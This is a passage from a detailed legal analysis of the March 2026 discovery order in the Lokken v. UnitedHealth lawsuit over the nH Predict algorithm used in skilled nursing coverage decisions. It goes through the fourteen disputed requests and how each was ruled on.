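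The plaintiffs had also asked UnitedHealth to name everyone responsible for training medical directors and care coordinators. According to their motion, the company named four trainers of medical directors in June and six in November. The plaintiffs then learned about Van Dam and Arends from another source, and in December UnitedHealth confirmed that both had trained medical directors.

In January the company said it had named only the "key individuals" who trained staff for continued-stay reviews in skilled nursing facilities. By February it counted nine people, including some who may have trained only care coordinators.

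The plaintiffs said that each answer revealed a limit UnitedHealth had not previously disclosed. They were wrong about one, because UnitedHealth had stated in its June answers that it was responding only about skilled nursing facilities. The restriction to "key individuals" is harder to defend, since the plaintiffs had asked for all individuals.

In another request, the plaintiffs asked how many claims UnitedHealth had "processed using nH Predict". UnitedHealth replied that it did not "process" claims with the program and had no documents. It could not have given the same answer if the plaintiffs had asked how many patients had an nH Predict report.

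One of the most important gaps, concerning prior authorization, came to light only after the plaintiffs had filed their motion. In June and November 2025, UnitedHealth objected to a request for denial figures on the ground that nH Predict "is not used in the prior authorization process". This was accurate for 2025, but the request went back to 2017, and Druga's declaration of 4 February 2026 acknowledged that the tool had been used there earlier. UnitedHealth's November offer of figures covered only continued stays, so it left out the prior authorization denials from 2019 to May 2023, when reviewers were still running the reports.

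The plaintiffs' account is not fully reliable either. They say UnitedHealth first agreed on 22 December to respond to four requests, including two about the number and rate of denials, but the company had already offered some data for those two in November.

### The second motion to compel

By 11 November the plaintiffs considered talks on nine of the requests to be deadlocked and suggested taking the dispute to Elkins informally. Under her informal procedure, each side sends a short letter and she rules after a phone call. This is quicker than a formal motion, but both sides must agree to it, and neither can appeal the result to Tunheim. The parties instead kept exchanging letters into January.

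The parties still disagreed about the scope of the claims Tunheim had left in the case. In a letter on 12 November, UnitedHealth said the only relevant question was whether it had used nH Predict instead of clinical staff and physicians to make decisions. The plaintiffs said that they could also seek evidence that UnitedHealth had broken other promises in the Evidence of Coverage, and that the court had already rejected the company's position twice.

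Both sides cited the September hearing. Elkins had said she did not see where Tunheim had limited discovery "to a narrower theory", which helped the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth pointed to her description of the case as a challenge to the "systemic use of nH Predict", but she was summarizing the plaintiffs' argument. Neither remark settled which documents UnitedHealth had to produce, because the motion she decided that day was about splitting discovery.

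The plaintiffs filed their new motion on 28 January 2026. It covered ten requests for production and four interrogatories, as well as the broader disputes over dates, types of facility and the scope of the contract claims. UnitedHealth replied on 4 February with a brief and four sworn declarations. It called the plaintiffs' requests a "fishing expedition" and asked Elkins to deny the motion in full. She held a hearing on 11 February, 16 days before the deadline for producing most of the documents.

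## The March 2026 order on the tool, its design and its oversight

Elkins ruled on 9 March 2026, 26 days after the hearing. She wrote that her September order "should have made it clear" to UnitedHealth that discovery would go far beyond the named plaintiffs, yet many of the same issues were before her again. The plaintiffs won most of the discovery they wanted about nH Predict, including the names of the people who developed it and the records of the board that oversees UnitedHealth's AI. They did not get its source code, or documents on the types of facility for which UnitedHealth says it does not use the program.

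### The test Elkins applied

In her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Elkins started from Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It allows a party to obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, unless the material is privileged, as confidential legal advice is. To judge proportionality, a court considers:

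- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the dispute
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The plaintiffs first had to show that the information they sought was relevant, and UnitedHealth then had to justify its refusal to provide it. In *Hofer v. Mack Trucks* (1992), the Eighth Circuit required "some threshold showing of relevance" before a party must produce information, to prevent "fishing expeditions" in discovery. UnitedHealth quoted that warning, while the plaintiffs quoted the description in *Hofer* of the discovery rule as "liberal in scope and interpretation".

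Elkins listed the proportionality factors but did not go through them one by one. Most of her rulings depend on whether a document would help show how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. She also noted that judges have "very wide discretion" over discovery, which makes rulings like these hard to overturn.

Sworn evidence also affected the rulings. The plaintiffs argued that a company claiming an undue burden must support the claim with evidence. UnitedHealth filed four declarations, but none estimated the cost of searching for documents on the program's design or for documents from before July 2019. One declaration stated where naviHealth uses nH Predict, and that statement decided the ruling on facilities.

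Elkins did not decide whether the plaintiffs could pursue promises in the Evidence of Coverage other than the one about who makes decisions. She quoted both of Tunheim's statements on the contract claims but did not choose between the two sides' readings of them. She did not need to for these six demands, because what she ordered concerns either nH Predict or reviews of nursing facility care.

| Demand | UnitedHealth's main objection | Ruling |
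|---|---|---|
| Request 4: policies, procedures and training for reviewing post-acute care | It was already producing enough; earlier years and other facilities were irrelevant | Granted for skilled nursing facilities, from 1 January 2017 |
| Request 5: all documents discussing or analyzing nH Predict, including its compliance with medical standards | Too broad; rests on a "faulty premise" | Granted, except for documents on medical standards |
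| Request 7: all documents on the program's development, approval and use, including its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines | Documents on its use were enough; the code was irrelevant | Granted, except for the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Interrogatory 11: everyone involved in developing, implementing or approving the program | "Faulty premise"; could include everyone who had used it | Granted |
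| Request 19: the AI Review Board's records on nH Predict | Internal oversight has no bearing on the contract | Granted |
| Interrogatory 12: the board's members | Internal oversight has no bearing on the contract | Granted |

### Why the documents go back to 2017

UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before 1 July 2019, when naviHealth began using nH Predict for UnitedHealth members. It pointed out that the named plaintiffs' denials came between 2022 and March 2024. It argued that earlier documents about the program could only concern naviHealth's other customers, and that it would have to remove the health information of those customers' patients. It also cited *Cargill v. Ron Burge* (2012), in which a court in the same district refused to order discovery of older insurance claims.

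The plaintiffs wanted to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it adopted the program. Elkins agreed that any change in those practices was directly relevant, including changes in training, incentives, discipline and denials. She wrote that information from 2017 to 2019 could be circumstantial evidence of a breach, meaning evidence from which a court can infer a breach without direct proof. She did not discuss *Cargill* or the other customers' patients.

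For example, if a 2018 manual instructed reviewers to extend a stay a week at a time while therapy notes showed progress, and a 2020 manual instructed them to plan for discharge on the forecast date, the change would support the plaintiffs' account, even without either manual stating that software makes the decision. If the only difference were a new paragraph on scheduling reviews, the manuals would support UnitedHealth's account.

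The comparison has a weakness because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth and its program on the same day. A change after July 2019 could be due to nH Predict, new managers, new physicians, or the pandemic, which began less than a year later. Documents explaining why a practice changed would therefore be more useful than figures showing that it did.

Elkins cited the Senate subcommittee's report as an example of why the period mattered. In wording close to the plaintiffs' own, she wrote that UnitedHealth's denial rate "more than doubled" after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the subcommittee's figures cover prior authorization and begin in 2019, and naviHealth came in midway through that year, so they give no separate rate for the period before it. The older documents could provide that rate.

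Her footnote dates the Senate report to 17 October 2022, but it came out on 17 October 2024, and she gives the right month and year in the main text. Both sides' briefs contain the same mistake. The error does not affect the ruling, but a reader who relied on the footnote would wrongly place the report before some of the denials in the case.

The plaintiffs' requests generally covered documents from 14 November 2017 onward. For Request 4, Elkins ordered documents from 1 January 2017, more than ten months earlier than the plaintiffs had asked, and did not explain why. She set no starting date for Requests 5, 7 and 19, so the plaintiffs' date presumably applies.

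That could limit what the plaintiffs learn about the program's origins. naviHealth has published results going back to 2014, so its staff may have done much of the design work before November 2017. But the plaintiffs' instructions also call for older documents needed to understand later ones, and these may cover some of that earlier work.

### Skilled nursing facilities but not other facilities

UnitedHealth refused to produce documents about inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, saying naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Its evidence was one paragraph of Druga's declaration. Elkins accepted this evidence because the plaintiffs had offered nothing to contradict it.

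She relied on *Bredemus v. International Paper* (2008), a personal injury case about chemicals at a wood treatment plant. As UnitedHealth Group describes it, the plaintiffs wanted documents on certain chemicals, and the defendants submitted testimony and records showing that the plant's mixtures had never contained them. The court refused the request.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, the patients' lawyers argued that they should not have to take UnitedHealth's word, because naviHealth also reviews care at the other facilities. They added that UnitedHealth had refused inpatient rehabilitation to two plaintiffs, Hull and Perry. UnitedHealth replied that its records show it approved Perry's request, and that Hull had described a stay in such a facility but had not said that UnitedHealth refused to pay for one. No plaintiff alleges a denial of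 long-term acute care.

Druga signed her declaration a week after the plaintiffs filed their motion, so they could not answer it in their brief. But the Senate report they had already cited contained a possible reply. The January 2022 presentation notes in that report suggest that staff used nH Predict when choosing where a patient should go, although UnitedHealth denies that the program decided admissions, and the notes are weaker evidence than a sworn statement.

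Druga also wrote in the present tense, although the proposed class period began in 2019. For prior authorization, she distinguished naviHealth's current practice from its earlier practice. She made no such distinction for the other facilities, which suggests that naviHealth never used the program for them, but she did not say so outright.

This ruling is somewhat inconsistent with the one on dates. Elkins allowed the plaintiffs to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it adopted nH Predict, but not between facilities where it used the program and facilities where it did not. Comparing facilities could be just as informative, because UnitedHealth's denial rates rose steeply at both kinds. If its policies became stricter everywhere, the program is less likely to have caused the rise at nursing facilities.

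The refused documents might therefore have helped UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs also did not ask for them on this ground in their brief. They argued instead that the other facilities were part of their claims, and under *Hofer* they had to show why the documents mattered.

### How much UnitedHealth must produce about the program

The plaintiffs asked in Request 4 for documents "sufficient to show" UnitedHealth's policies and training. The company can satisfy this request with manuals and training slides, without producing every email about them. Request 5 is far broader because it covers "all" documents discussing or analyzing nH Predict.

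UnitedHealth had complained that similar wording in Request 7 could cover any document containing the program's name. Elkins nevertheless ordered the company to produce all documents and communications "analyzing or discussing nH Predict". Druga did not explain why naviHealth stopped running the program's reports for prior authorization in May 2023, but the order should cover any emails about the reason.

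Elkins refused the part of Request 5 about compliance with generally accepted standards of medical practice, calling it too broad and burdensome. It is unclear exactly what this excludes, because the plaintiffs had asked about nH Predict's own compliance with those standards. UnitedHealth must produce documents about nH Predict but not documents about medical standards, and an email from a physician complaining that the forecasts were medically unsound would be about both. Elkins probably meant to exclude documents about medical standards in general, but the lawyers could dispute that.

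### The people who designed nH Predict

The plaintiffs wanted the program's history so they could learn how it works, what its developers hoped to achieve, what benefits the developers expected, and whether they meant it to "supplant physician decision-making". The plaintiffs called the developers "material deponents", meaning people whose sworn testimony they would need.

UnitedHealth replied that documents on the program's use would cover the same points and that the trainers it had already named could testify about its purpose. Elkins sided with the plaintiffs. She wrote that UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict was "at the heart" of their claims and that the identity of the people who designed and implemented it was "plainly relevant".

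A trainer may know how staff were supposed to use the program without knowing what its designers intended or which alternatives they rejected. But the designers' intentions are only indirect evidence of what happened later. The designers may have built a planning aid that managers turned into a limit, which is close to what several former employees told STAT. Or they may have meant the program to replace physicians, who then ignored it.

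Elkins wrote that UnitedHealth agreed on this point and had produced, or was producing, the material. That overstates the company's position. On the page of its brief that she cited, UnitedHealth offered documents on how it used and implemented nH Predict, but it objected to producing all documents on the program's development, design, creation and approval.

Elkins granted Interrogatory 11 without narrowing it, despite UnitedHealth's warning that "implementation" could include everyone who had used the program. The interrogatory also covers people involved in the program's compliance with medical standards and the company's contracts. The plaintiffs may therefore learn who considered whether the forecasts were medically sound, even though she refused them documents on medical standards.

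### Why Elkins left the "faulty premise" for later

UnitedHealth objected that Requests 5 and 7 and Interrogatory 11 assumed it used nH Predict to make coverage determinations, which it denies. The plaintiffs had defined nH Predict as a tool "used by You in making coverage determinations", so an unqualified answer might have looked like an admission. But UnitedHealth could deny the premise and still answer, as it had when it produced documents for other requests while preserving its objections.

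In her ruling on Interrogatory 11, Elkins called this an argument about the merits, which the parties could address later. If such an argument could defeat a discovery request, a defendant could block one simply by denying the allegation behind it. UnitedHealth had written in its own responses that the remaining claims involved whether it used the program to make coverage determinations. Documents that help answer that question are relevant whichever side they favor. For example, the developers' files would help UnitedHealth if they showed that physicians had no access to the forecasts.

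UnitedHealth's denial failed for nursing facilities but succeeded for the other facilities, although Druga swore to both. Elkins did not explain the difference, but the reason is probably that the company admits using nH Predict during nursing facility stays and disputes only the program's part in the decisions to end them. For the other facilities, it denied any use, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

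### The AI Review Board

UnitedHealth argued that the AI Review Board's records were irrelevant because patients cannot sue a company for breaking its own internal policies. It cited *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), in which a court dismissed a contract claim based on such a policy. Elkins did not discuss *Dyer*. She found that documents on UnitedHealth's review and oversight of nH Predict, and the names of the people responsible, were "directly relevant to its alleged conduct".

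The plaintiffs can use the board's records without claiming that breaking the board's rules breached a contract. If managers told the board that physicians read nH Predict's forecast before deciding on coverage, that would be evidence of how UnitedHealth used the program. If the board approved nH Predict only for planning discharges, the record would help the company if staff kept to that limit. The two sides' briefs do not show whether the board ever reviewed nH Predict.

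In Request 19, the plaintiffs also asked for reports on UnitedHealth's "use of AI generally". Elkins granted the request, but she described and justified only the part about nH Predict. She also refused documents on internal investigations into the company's other algorithms, so she probably did not mean to make UnitedHealth produce the board's files on every AI system.

### What the plaintiffs can test without the source code

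Elkins was "not persuaded" that nH Predict's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines were relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had said the plaintiffs did not even try to explain why they needed the data, rules and code, and in their brief the plaintiffs did discuss only the program's development in general. They therefore lost on relevance, before the question of burden arose. UnitedHealth did not argue in its brief that the code was a trade secret.

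The refusal is consistent with Tunheim's ruling, which let patients sue over who made the decisions, not over how accurate the forecasts were. UnitedHealth could have used even an accurate forecast in place of a physician's judgment, while a physician could have ignored a poor one. The code would not show whether physicians made the decisions or UnitedHealth relied on the forecasts instead.

But the plaintiffs' experts cannot run the program to see why it gave a patient 17 days instead of 24. They also cannot examine the records behind the forecasts to see whether those records include stays that insurers had cut short, or whether naviHealth still compares patients with those at a selected group of efficient facilities. If naviHealth changed the program after UnitedHealth bought it, design documents may describe the change, but the experts could not measure its effect directly.

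They could estimate some of this from the program's reports on individual patients. With enough reports, they could see whether forecasts for similar patients became shorter over the years. They could also compare forecasts with actual stays, but that would be a poor test of accuracy. If UnitedHealth stops paying on the forecast date and the patient goes home, the forecast will appear correct.

The lawyers may also disagree about what Elkins excluded. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works but not its "rules", and a memo on how the program selects similar patients could count as either. Excluding medical guidelines may make no difference, because UnitedHealth said in its objections that nH Predict "is not based on medical guidelines". That statement supports the plaintiffs' argument that a forecast cannot replace Medicare's test for coverage.

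### When coverage ends on the forecast date

Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay for Ruth, the invented patient with the broken hip. Her coordinator sets a review for day 16, and a medical director ends her coverage on day 17. (The example ignores Medicare's two-day notice requirement, which would make the end date slightly later.) Suppose the plaintiffs also find the same pattern in thousands of other files.

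Physicians may rely on the forecast and end coverage when the predicted days run out, but the pattern could appear even if no physician ever saw a forecast. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, and coverage normally ends only after a review. Ruth may have stopped needing daily skilled care by day 12, but nobody reviewed her case until day 16. If the coordinator had chosen day 20, her coverage would have ended on day 21. In that case the forecast affected the timing of the physician's review but not the decision.

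To tell these explanations apart, the plaintiffs would need patients whose review dates were not close to their forecast dates. Some should exist, because coordinators can set the schedule using their own judgment. Consider three patients who had all stopped needing daily skilled care by day 12:

| Patient | Forecast | Review | End of coverage if physicians follow the forecast | End of coverage if physicians judge the patient's condition |
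|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 17 days | Day 16 | Day 17 | Day 17 |
| Second patient | 24 days | Day 16 | Day 24 | Day 17 |
| Third patient | 17 days | Day 12 | Day 17 | Day 13 |

Ruth's case fits both explanations, so thousands of cases like hers would not show which one is correct. The other two patients' end dates would show whether physicians were following the forecast.

In this example, following the forecast gives two of the patients extra days, but it would harm patients who still needed daily skilled care on day 16. A physician judging their condition would extend coverage for all of them, while a physician following the forecast would extend it for those with a 24-day forecast and end it for those with a 17-day forecast.

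For each patient, the comparison would require:

- the nH Predict report and the date staff ran it
- the review schedule, including any changes and who made them
- the nursing and therapy notes available at the review
- the coordinator's referral and the medical director's review form
- any computer log showing whether the physician opened the report

The documents Elkins ordered could help explain the pattern. A policy of having coordinators schedule reviews just before the forecast date would make the innocent explanation more likely. An email with instructions for physicians to treat that date as the last day of coverage would be strong evidence that they relied on the forecast. Design documents might show whether the software suggests a review date and whether physicians can see the forecast when they decide.

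But these six rulings do not clearly give the plaintiffs individual patients' records from across the class. UnitedHealth has produced the named plaintiffs' records, including any nH Predict reports, but eight people are too few to establish a pattern. For the wider class, it agreed to provide the number of notices ending nursing facility coverage and templates of the program's reports. Neither would link a patient's forecast to the date coverage ended. UnitedHealth says it offered a random sample of class members' records before the motion, which could provide that link if it includes the forecasts and review dates.

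## The March 2026 order on money, investigations and staff

The plaintiffs' other eight requests concerned UnitedHealth's finances, investigations of the company, and naviHealth's staff. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Elkins refused one and granted seven in part or with limits. The most valuable records the plaintiffs won were probably those on how naviHealth evaluated and disciplined its care coordinators. STAT reported that naviHealth had judged these employees against nH Predict's forecasts.

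### Why UnitedHealth bought naviHealth

In Request 12, the plaintiffs asked for all documents about the May 2020 purchase of naviHealth. They allege that UnitedHealth bought the company to increase profits through a review process that favored denials. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* said the documents would show what UnitedHealth hoped to gain, what it planned to change at naviHealth, and whether it meant to replace physicians' judgment.

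UnitedHealth answered that its motives for the purchase were irrelevant to whether it later broke a contract. It cited *Churlik v. Gate City Bank* (2024), in which a federal court in Minnesota said that a claim under the implied covenant of good faith requires a motive beyond maximizing profit. UnitedHealth added that naviHealth had businesses unrelated to nursing facilities, and that lawyers had worked on so much of the deal that sorting out the privileged papers would take many hours.

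Elkins ordered only the documents about buying naviHealth "to address post-acute care claims" and those about projected savings on such claims. She called them "directly relevant" and did not discuss *Churlik*. A savings projection may describe what UnitedHealth planned to do, so the plaintiffs can use it without relying on motive.

For example, suppose a projection assumed that the average nursing facility stay would fall from 20 days to 16. If it attributed the reduction to arranging home care sooner, the document would help UnitedHealth. If it attributed the reduction to coordinators holding patients to the forecast, it would help the plaintiffs. An unexplained savings figure would help neither side much, since better planning and wrongful denials both reduce costs.

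naviHealth was already managing care for UnitedHealth's members before the sale, so UnitedHealth may have based its projections partly on those members' stays. That would make the projections more informative than a seller's estimates.

Elkins had limited her ruling on policies to nursing facilities, but she did not limit this one that way. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what UnitedHealth expected to save at facilities where it says it does not use nH Predict.

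### Revenue and profit

Elkins entirely refused only Request 13, which sought documents showing each defendant's value, revenue and profits. The plaintiffs had argued that the figures would show UnitedHealth's motive, how much it gained from nH Predict, and the damages it might owe.

UnitedHealth relied on the usual measure of contract damages, which puts the injured party where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If a patient paid $10,000 for care that UnitedHealth should have covered, the loss is $10,000, regardless of the company's profit that year. Elkins agreed that the company's value, earnings and revenue had no bearing on damages for breach of contract. She did not separately address motive.

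The plaintiffs had a weaker case for this request after Tunheim's February 2025 ruling. He had dismissed their unjust enrichment claim, to which UnitedHealth's gains could have been relevant. UnitedHealth also cited *Skinner v. Aetna* (1984), in which a court found that an insurer's finances were relevant only to punitive damages. The dismissals had left the plaintiffs with less basis for seeking punitive damages.

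The refusal may not hurt the plaintiffs much. UnitedHealth Group publishes accounts for the whole company, and it had offered the plaintiffs information on the premiums class members paid. Premiums are more useful than profits for the plaintiffs' theory that members received a less valuable plan than the one they bought. But the plaintiffs will not get separate accounts for naviHealth, and it is unclear whether they will learn how much naviHealth saved UnitedHealth after the purchase.

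### Government investigations and "cloned" discovery

In Request 14, the plaintiffs asked for all documents about internal or government investigations of UnitedHealth's practices, including its use of nH Predict and other algorithms to decide claims. In Request 15, they asked for everything UnitedHealth had given any government body about how it decides medical claims. They later limited Request 15 to post-acute care, but Elkins quoted the original wording.

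UnitedHealth objected that this was "cloned" discovery, a request for whatever a party handed over in another case or investigation rather than for documents on a specific subject. Such requests can include irrelevant documents, because an investigator may have asked about subjects unrelated to the lawsuit. In *Midwest Gas v. Indiana Gas* (2000), the plaintiffs wanted every document the other side had exchanged with the Justice Department since 1995. The judge refused and wrote that their lawyers "must do their own work".

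The plaintiffs replied that UnitedHealth had already found these documents and removed the privileged ones, so copying them again would cost little. That argument was good for Request 15 but weaker for Request 14, which also covered emails about the investigations and the company's own internal inquiries. UnitedHealth said those inquiries are almost always directed by lawyers and rarely produce a neat set of files.

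The two sides also disagreed about the Senate subcommittee's inquiry, which the plaintiffs said had examined "exactly the same practices". UnitedHealth pointed out that the Senate report also covers other tools, such as the company's automatic approval model. The inquiry was therefore broader than the lawsuit, but the parts about nH Predict were plainly relevant.

Elkins agreed that the requests were too broad, especially for a company in such a heavily regulated business, citing *Midwest Gas*. But she ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about government investigations of nH Predict or of other AI tools used for post-acute care claims. Her ruling refers to investigations by a "governmental agency or regulatory body". UnitedHealth would struggle to argue that this phrase excludes a Senate subcommittee, because she cited the Senate report as an example of a relevant investigation.

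The plaintiffs could therefore see much more than the Senate staff published, since the staff quoted only a small part of what they collected. The ruling also covers communications about an investigation, which could include unprivileged emails about UnitedHealth's October 2024 statement to the subcommittee on the nH Predict presentation notes. Elkins did not rule on any particular claim of privilege. UnitedHealth said it would provide logs of the documents it withheld.

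The plaintiffs also cited civil and criminal investigations of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage business, which the company has disclosed in its annual report. It is less clear whether the ruling covers those investigations. In her reasoning, Elkins wrote that documents about government investigations of post-acute care claims "should be produced", whether or not the investigators looked at AI, but her formal ruling mentions only investigations related to nH Predict or AI tools. If an agency examined nursing facility denials without asking about software, the lawyers could disagree about whether UnitedHealth must produce the documents.

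### Internal investigations

Elkins refused to order UnitedHealth to produce documents on its internal investigations of "other algorithms or AI tools". She did not say whether it must produce documents from any internal investigation of nH Predict itself. It probably has to produce the unprivileged ones, because she separately ordered it to produce all documents analyzing or discussing the program.

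According to Becker's, the refused documents concern internal investigations "not connected to nH Predict or post-acute care". The refusal is somewhat broader, since it also covers an internal investigation of another algorithm that UnitedHealth used for post-acute care claims.

The plaintiffs may still get such a document if UnitedHealth gave it to the government. For example, the 2021 minutes on the automatic approval model concern a different tool from nH Predict, but they probably fall under the ruling on government investigations because UnitedHealth gave them to the Senate subcommittee.

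### Evaluations, pay and discipline

In Request 16, the plaintiffs asked how naviHealth evaluated its employees, set their goals and bonuses, and used measures such as length of stay. In Request 17, they asked for all documents about discipline for missing goals related to reviewing claims.

UnitedHealth had agreed to produce its criteria for evaluating medical directors who decided on continued nursing facility stays. It also offered documents showing that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied, though these would not necessarily rule out a bonus for short stays. UnitedHealth refused to produce the goals it set for care coordinators, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care and that their goals therefore could not show whether physicians relied on nH Predict.

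UnitedHealth objected to discovery on employee discipline, citing employees' privacy and *Carlson v. BNSF Railway* (2021), another Minnesota federal case. The plaintiff in *Carlson* wanted personnel records to show that bad reviews had pushed employees into improper conduct, and the court called that reasoning "too remote and speculative". The *Lokken* plaintiffs can point to a closer link, because STAT's documents describe goals based on nH Predict's forecasts.

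UnitedHealth also submitted its only sworn estimate of the time a search would take. Julie Karger, a senior director in personnel, said that naviHealth's files were in at least three databases and that nobody could search them all by keyword. She estimated at least one hour to pull each employee's records, or 2,300 hours for the company's 2,300 clinicians. At 40 hours a week, that would take one person more than a year or ten people about six weeks. The estimate did not include former employees or the time to read the files.

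Karger warned that the search might also be futile, because personnel files do not include managers' notes and may record a dismissal only as "involuntary". The file of Amber Lynch, the coordinator naviHealth fired in 2023, might not show how much her missed goals contributed to the decision. Managers' emails, which Request 17 also covers, would be more likely to show this.

Elkins agreed that the plaintiffs had not justified getting every employee's disciplinary records. She cited *Onwuka v. Federal Express* (1997), which requires a "compelling showing of relevance" before a company must disclose the personnel files of a whole class of employees. But she ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents from November 2017 onward on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators and medical directors. She called the coordinators' documents "directly relevant" without saying whether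 they met the *Onwuka* standard.

This limit may save UnitedHealth less work than it seems to. Prior-authorization reviewers, coordinators and medical directors make up about 2,080 of the 2,300 clinicians, so by Karger's estimate their files would still take about 2,080 hours to pull. If "coordinators" does not include the 460 prior-authorization reviewers, the figure falls to about 1,620 hours. But UnitedHealth would have trouble excluding the reviewers, because it counts them as care coordinators in its own brief. Former employees' files would add to either total.

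The starting date gives the plaintiffs records from before naviHealth worked for UnitedHealth, from the ten months it did so before the purchase, and from after the purchase. If managers enforced the forecasts more strictly after the purchase, as former employees told STAT, evaluations and warnings from the three periods should show the change.

### Why the coordinators matter

Pressure on coordinators can affect who loses coverage, because coordinators choose which cases physicians see. UnitedHealth is right, though, that a coordinator's goals cannot prove what a physician relied on.

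The disciplinary records could help show whether it did. Suppose a coordinator referred 10 of every 100 patients to a physician before a manager's warning about long stays, and 25 of every 100 patients in similar condition afterward. The warning would then probably have changed who faced a possible denial. If the number had stayed at 10, UnitedHealth could argue that its targets had little effect. To make this comparison, the plaintiffs would also need referral records, which the order does not clearly give them.

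The coordinators also matter because UnitedHealth promised that "Clinical Services Staff" and physicians would make decisions. The plaintiffs can argue that this promise covers a coordinator's decision to approve more days as well as a physician's decision to deny them. If managers did not let coordinators approve another week once the forecast had run out, UnitedHealth could have broken the promise before a physician saw the file. UnitedHealth could reply that coordinators still made their own decisions, and that it measured the targets across all of a coordinator's patients.

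### Who trained the staff

In Interrogatory 4, the plaintiffs asked UnitedHealth to name everyone who trained medical directors and care coordinators. The company had named nine people. Elkins ordered it to identify all employees responsible for training medical directors and coordinators "in the use of nH Predict".

This may leave out people who taught only Medicare's criteria, including some of those who trained medical directors on inpatient rehabilitation. It also requires UnitedHealth to address whether medical directors learn about the program. In its brief, UnitedHealth referred to people who trained both coordinators and medical directors "regarding the use of nH Predict". Those trainers could have told the physicians to ignore the forecasts or taught them how to use the forecasts in a review, and would be obvious witnesses on this point.

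### The staff behind 300 patients' notices

The plaintiffs asked UnitedHealth in Interrogatory 3 to identify everyone involved in decisions to issue a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. UnitedHealth interpreted this to mean only medical directors and listed only those who had reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases. It said a full list of medical directors and coordinators would include thousands of current and former employees.

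Elkins found that limiting the answer to the named plaintiffs "directly conflicts" with her September 2025 order refusing to split discovery. She also considered the number of employees. As a compromise, she ordered UnitedHealth to give the names, phone numbers and last known addresses of the medical directors and care coordinators involved in deciding to issue notices for 300 members of the putative class. Neither side's brief had proposed the number 300, and she did not explain why she chose it.

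The 300 patients are hard to choose because the proposed class consists of people who lost benefits due to nH Predict, and UnitedHealth says there are no such people. Elkins presumably meant members who received a notice ending their nursing facility coverage during the class period.

If UnitedHealth chose 300 of those patients at random, their records could support fairly precise estimates for the whole group. Suppose coverage ended within a day of the forecast date for 150 of them, or 50 percent. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence would be:

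1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The true share for the whole group would then probably be between about 44 and 56 percent. This range would be almost the same whether the group had 30,000 members or a million. It would be wider for any smaller part of the sample. With 50 patients from each of six years, for example, the margin for a single year would be about 14 points, so only a large change from one year to the next would be clear.

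But Elkins ordered only the names and contact details of staff, not the patients' records, and a list of names cannot show how often coverage ended near the forecast date. She also did not require UnitedHealth to choose the patients at random. If it chose 300 recent cases, they might reflect practices it adopted after the plaintiffs sued. The random sample of records that UnitedHealth had offered before the motion would have been more useful for statistical analysis.

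The list is better suited to finding witnesses. If the cases were random and spread evenly among current staff, 300 patients would lead to about 110 of the 122 medical directors. With one coordinator per patient, they would lead to only about 270 of the 1,500 coordinators. The plaintiffs could ask these employees whether they saw the forecasts and what happened when they disagreed with one. The last known addresses would help the plaintiffs find former employees, some of whom may speak more freely than current ones.

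### All 14 rulings

| Demand | Subject | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Request 4 | Policies and training for reviewing post-acute care | Granted, for skilled nursing facilities |
| Request 5 | Documents discussing or analyzing nH Predict | In part: not documents on medical standards |
| Request 7 | Development and use of nH Predict | In part: not the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines |
| Request 12 | Purchase of naviHealth | In part: only documents on post-acute care claims and projected savings on them |
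| Request 13 | Company value, revenue and profit | Refused |
| Request 14 | Internal and government investigations | In part: government investigations of nH Predict or AI tools in post-acute care claims |
| Request 15 | Documents given to government bodies | In part: same limit as Request 14 |
| Request 16 | Staff evaluations, goals and pay | In part: coordinators and medical directors, from November 2017 |
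| Request 17 | Staff discipline | In part: same limit as Request 16 |
| Request 19 | AI Review Board's records on nH Predict | Granted |
| Interrogatory 3 | Staff involved in issuing notices | With limits: for 300 class members |
| Interrogatory 4 | Trainers of medical directors and coordinators | With limits: training in the use of nH Predict |
| Interrogatory 11 | People who developed nH Predict | Granted |
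| Interrogatory 12 | Members of the AI Review Board | Granted |

Elkins granted four of the 14 requests, granted nine in part or with limits, and refused one. The four include Request 4 because she described it as granted, although she limited it to nursing facilities.

Elkins sorted the requests into seven categories, and the plaintiffs won at least something in each. Becker's reported that they did so in "six of seven categories". The mistake may come from the category on the purchase and finances, where Elkins refused Request 13 but granted part of Request 12. Becker's own list of what UnitedHealth must produce includes the purchase records.

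UnitedHealth must produce documents explaining how nH Predict works but can keep its source code and data private. The order therefore only partly matches the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, which suggests that courts may order companies to disclose the "inner workings" of such tools.

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce the documents and later extended the deadline. The original schedule was tight because the two sides had agreed on search terms only for Requests 4 and 5. The plaintiffs had expected to negotiate the terms for other requests, and whose files to search, after she ruled. By 30 March, UnitedHealth would have had to finish those talks, collect the files and review them for privilege.

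## The case since the order

UnitedHealth had 14 days, until 23 March 2026, to ask Judge Tunheim to overturn Elkins's discovery order. It appears not to have done so. Georgetown Law's public page on the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, listed 36 major filings as of 8 April, with none between the order of 9 March and a scheduling order of 31 March. The list is selective and may omit an objection, but UnitedHealth's next known step was to ask for more time to comply.

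An objection would probably have failed. A district judge overturns a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and Elkins had already refused or narrowed most of the requests that UnitedHealth called too broad.

### Two extensions of the deadline

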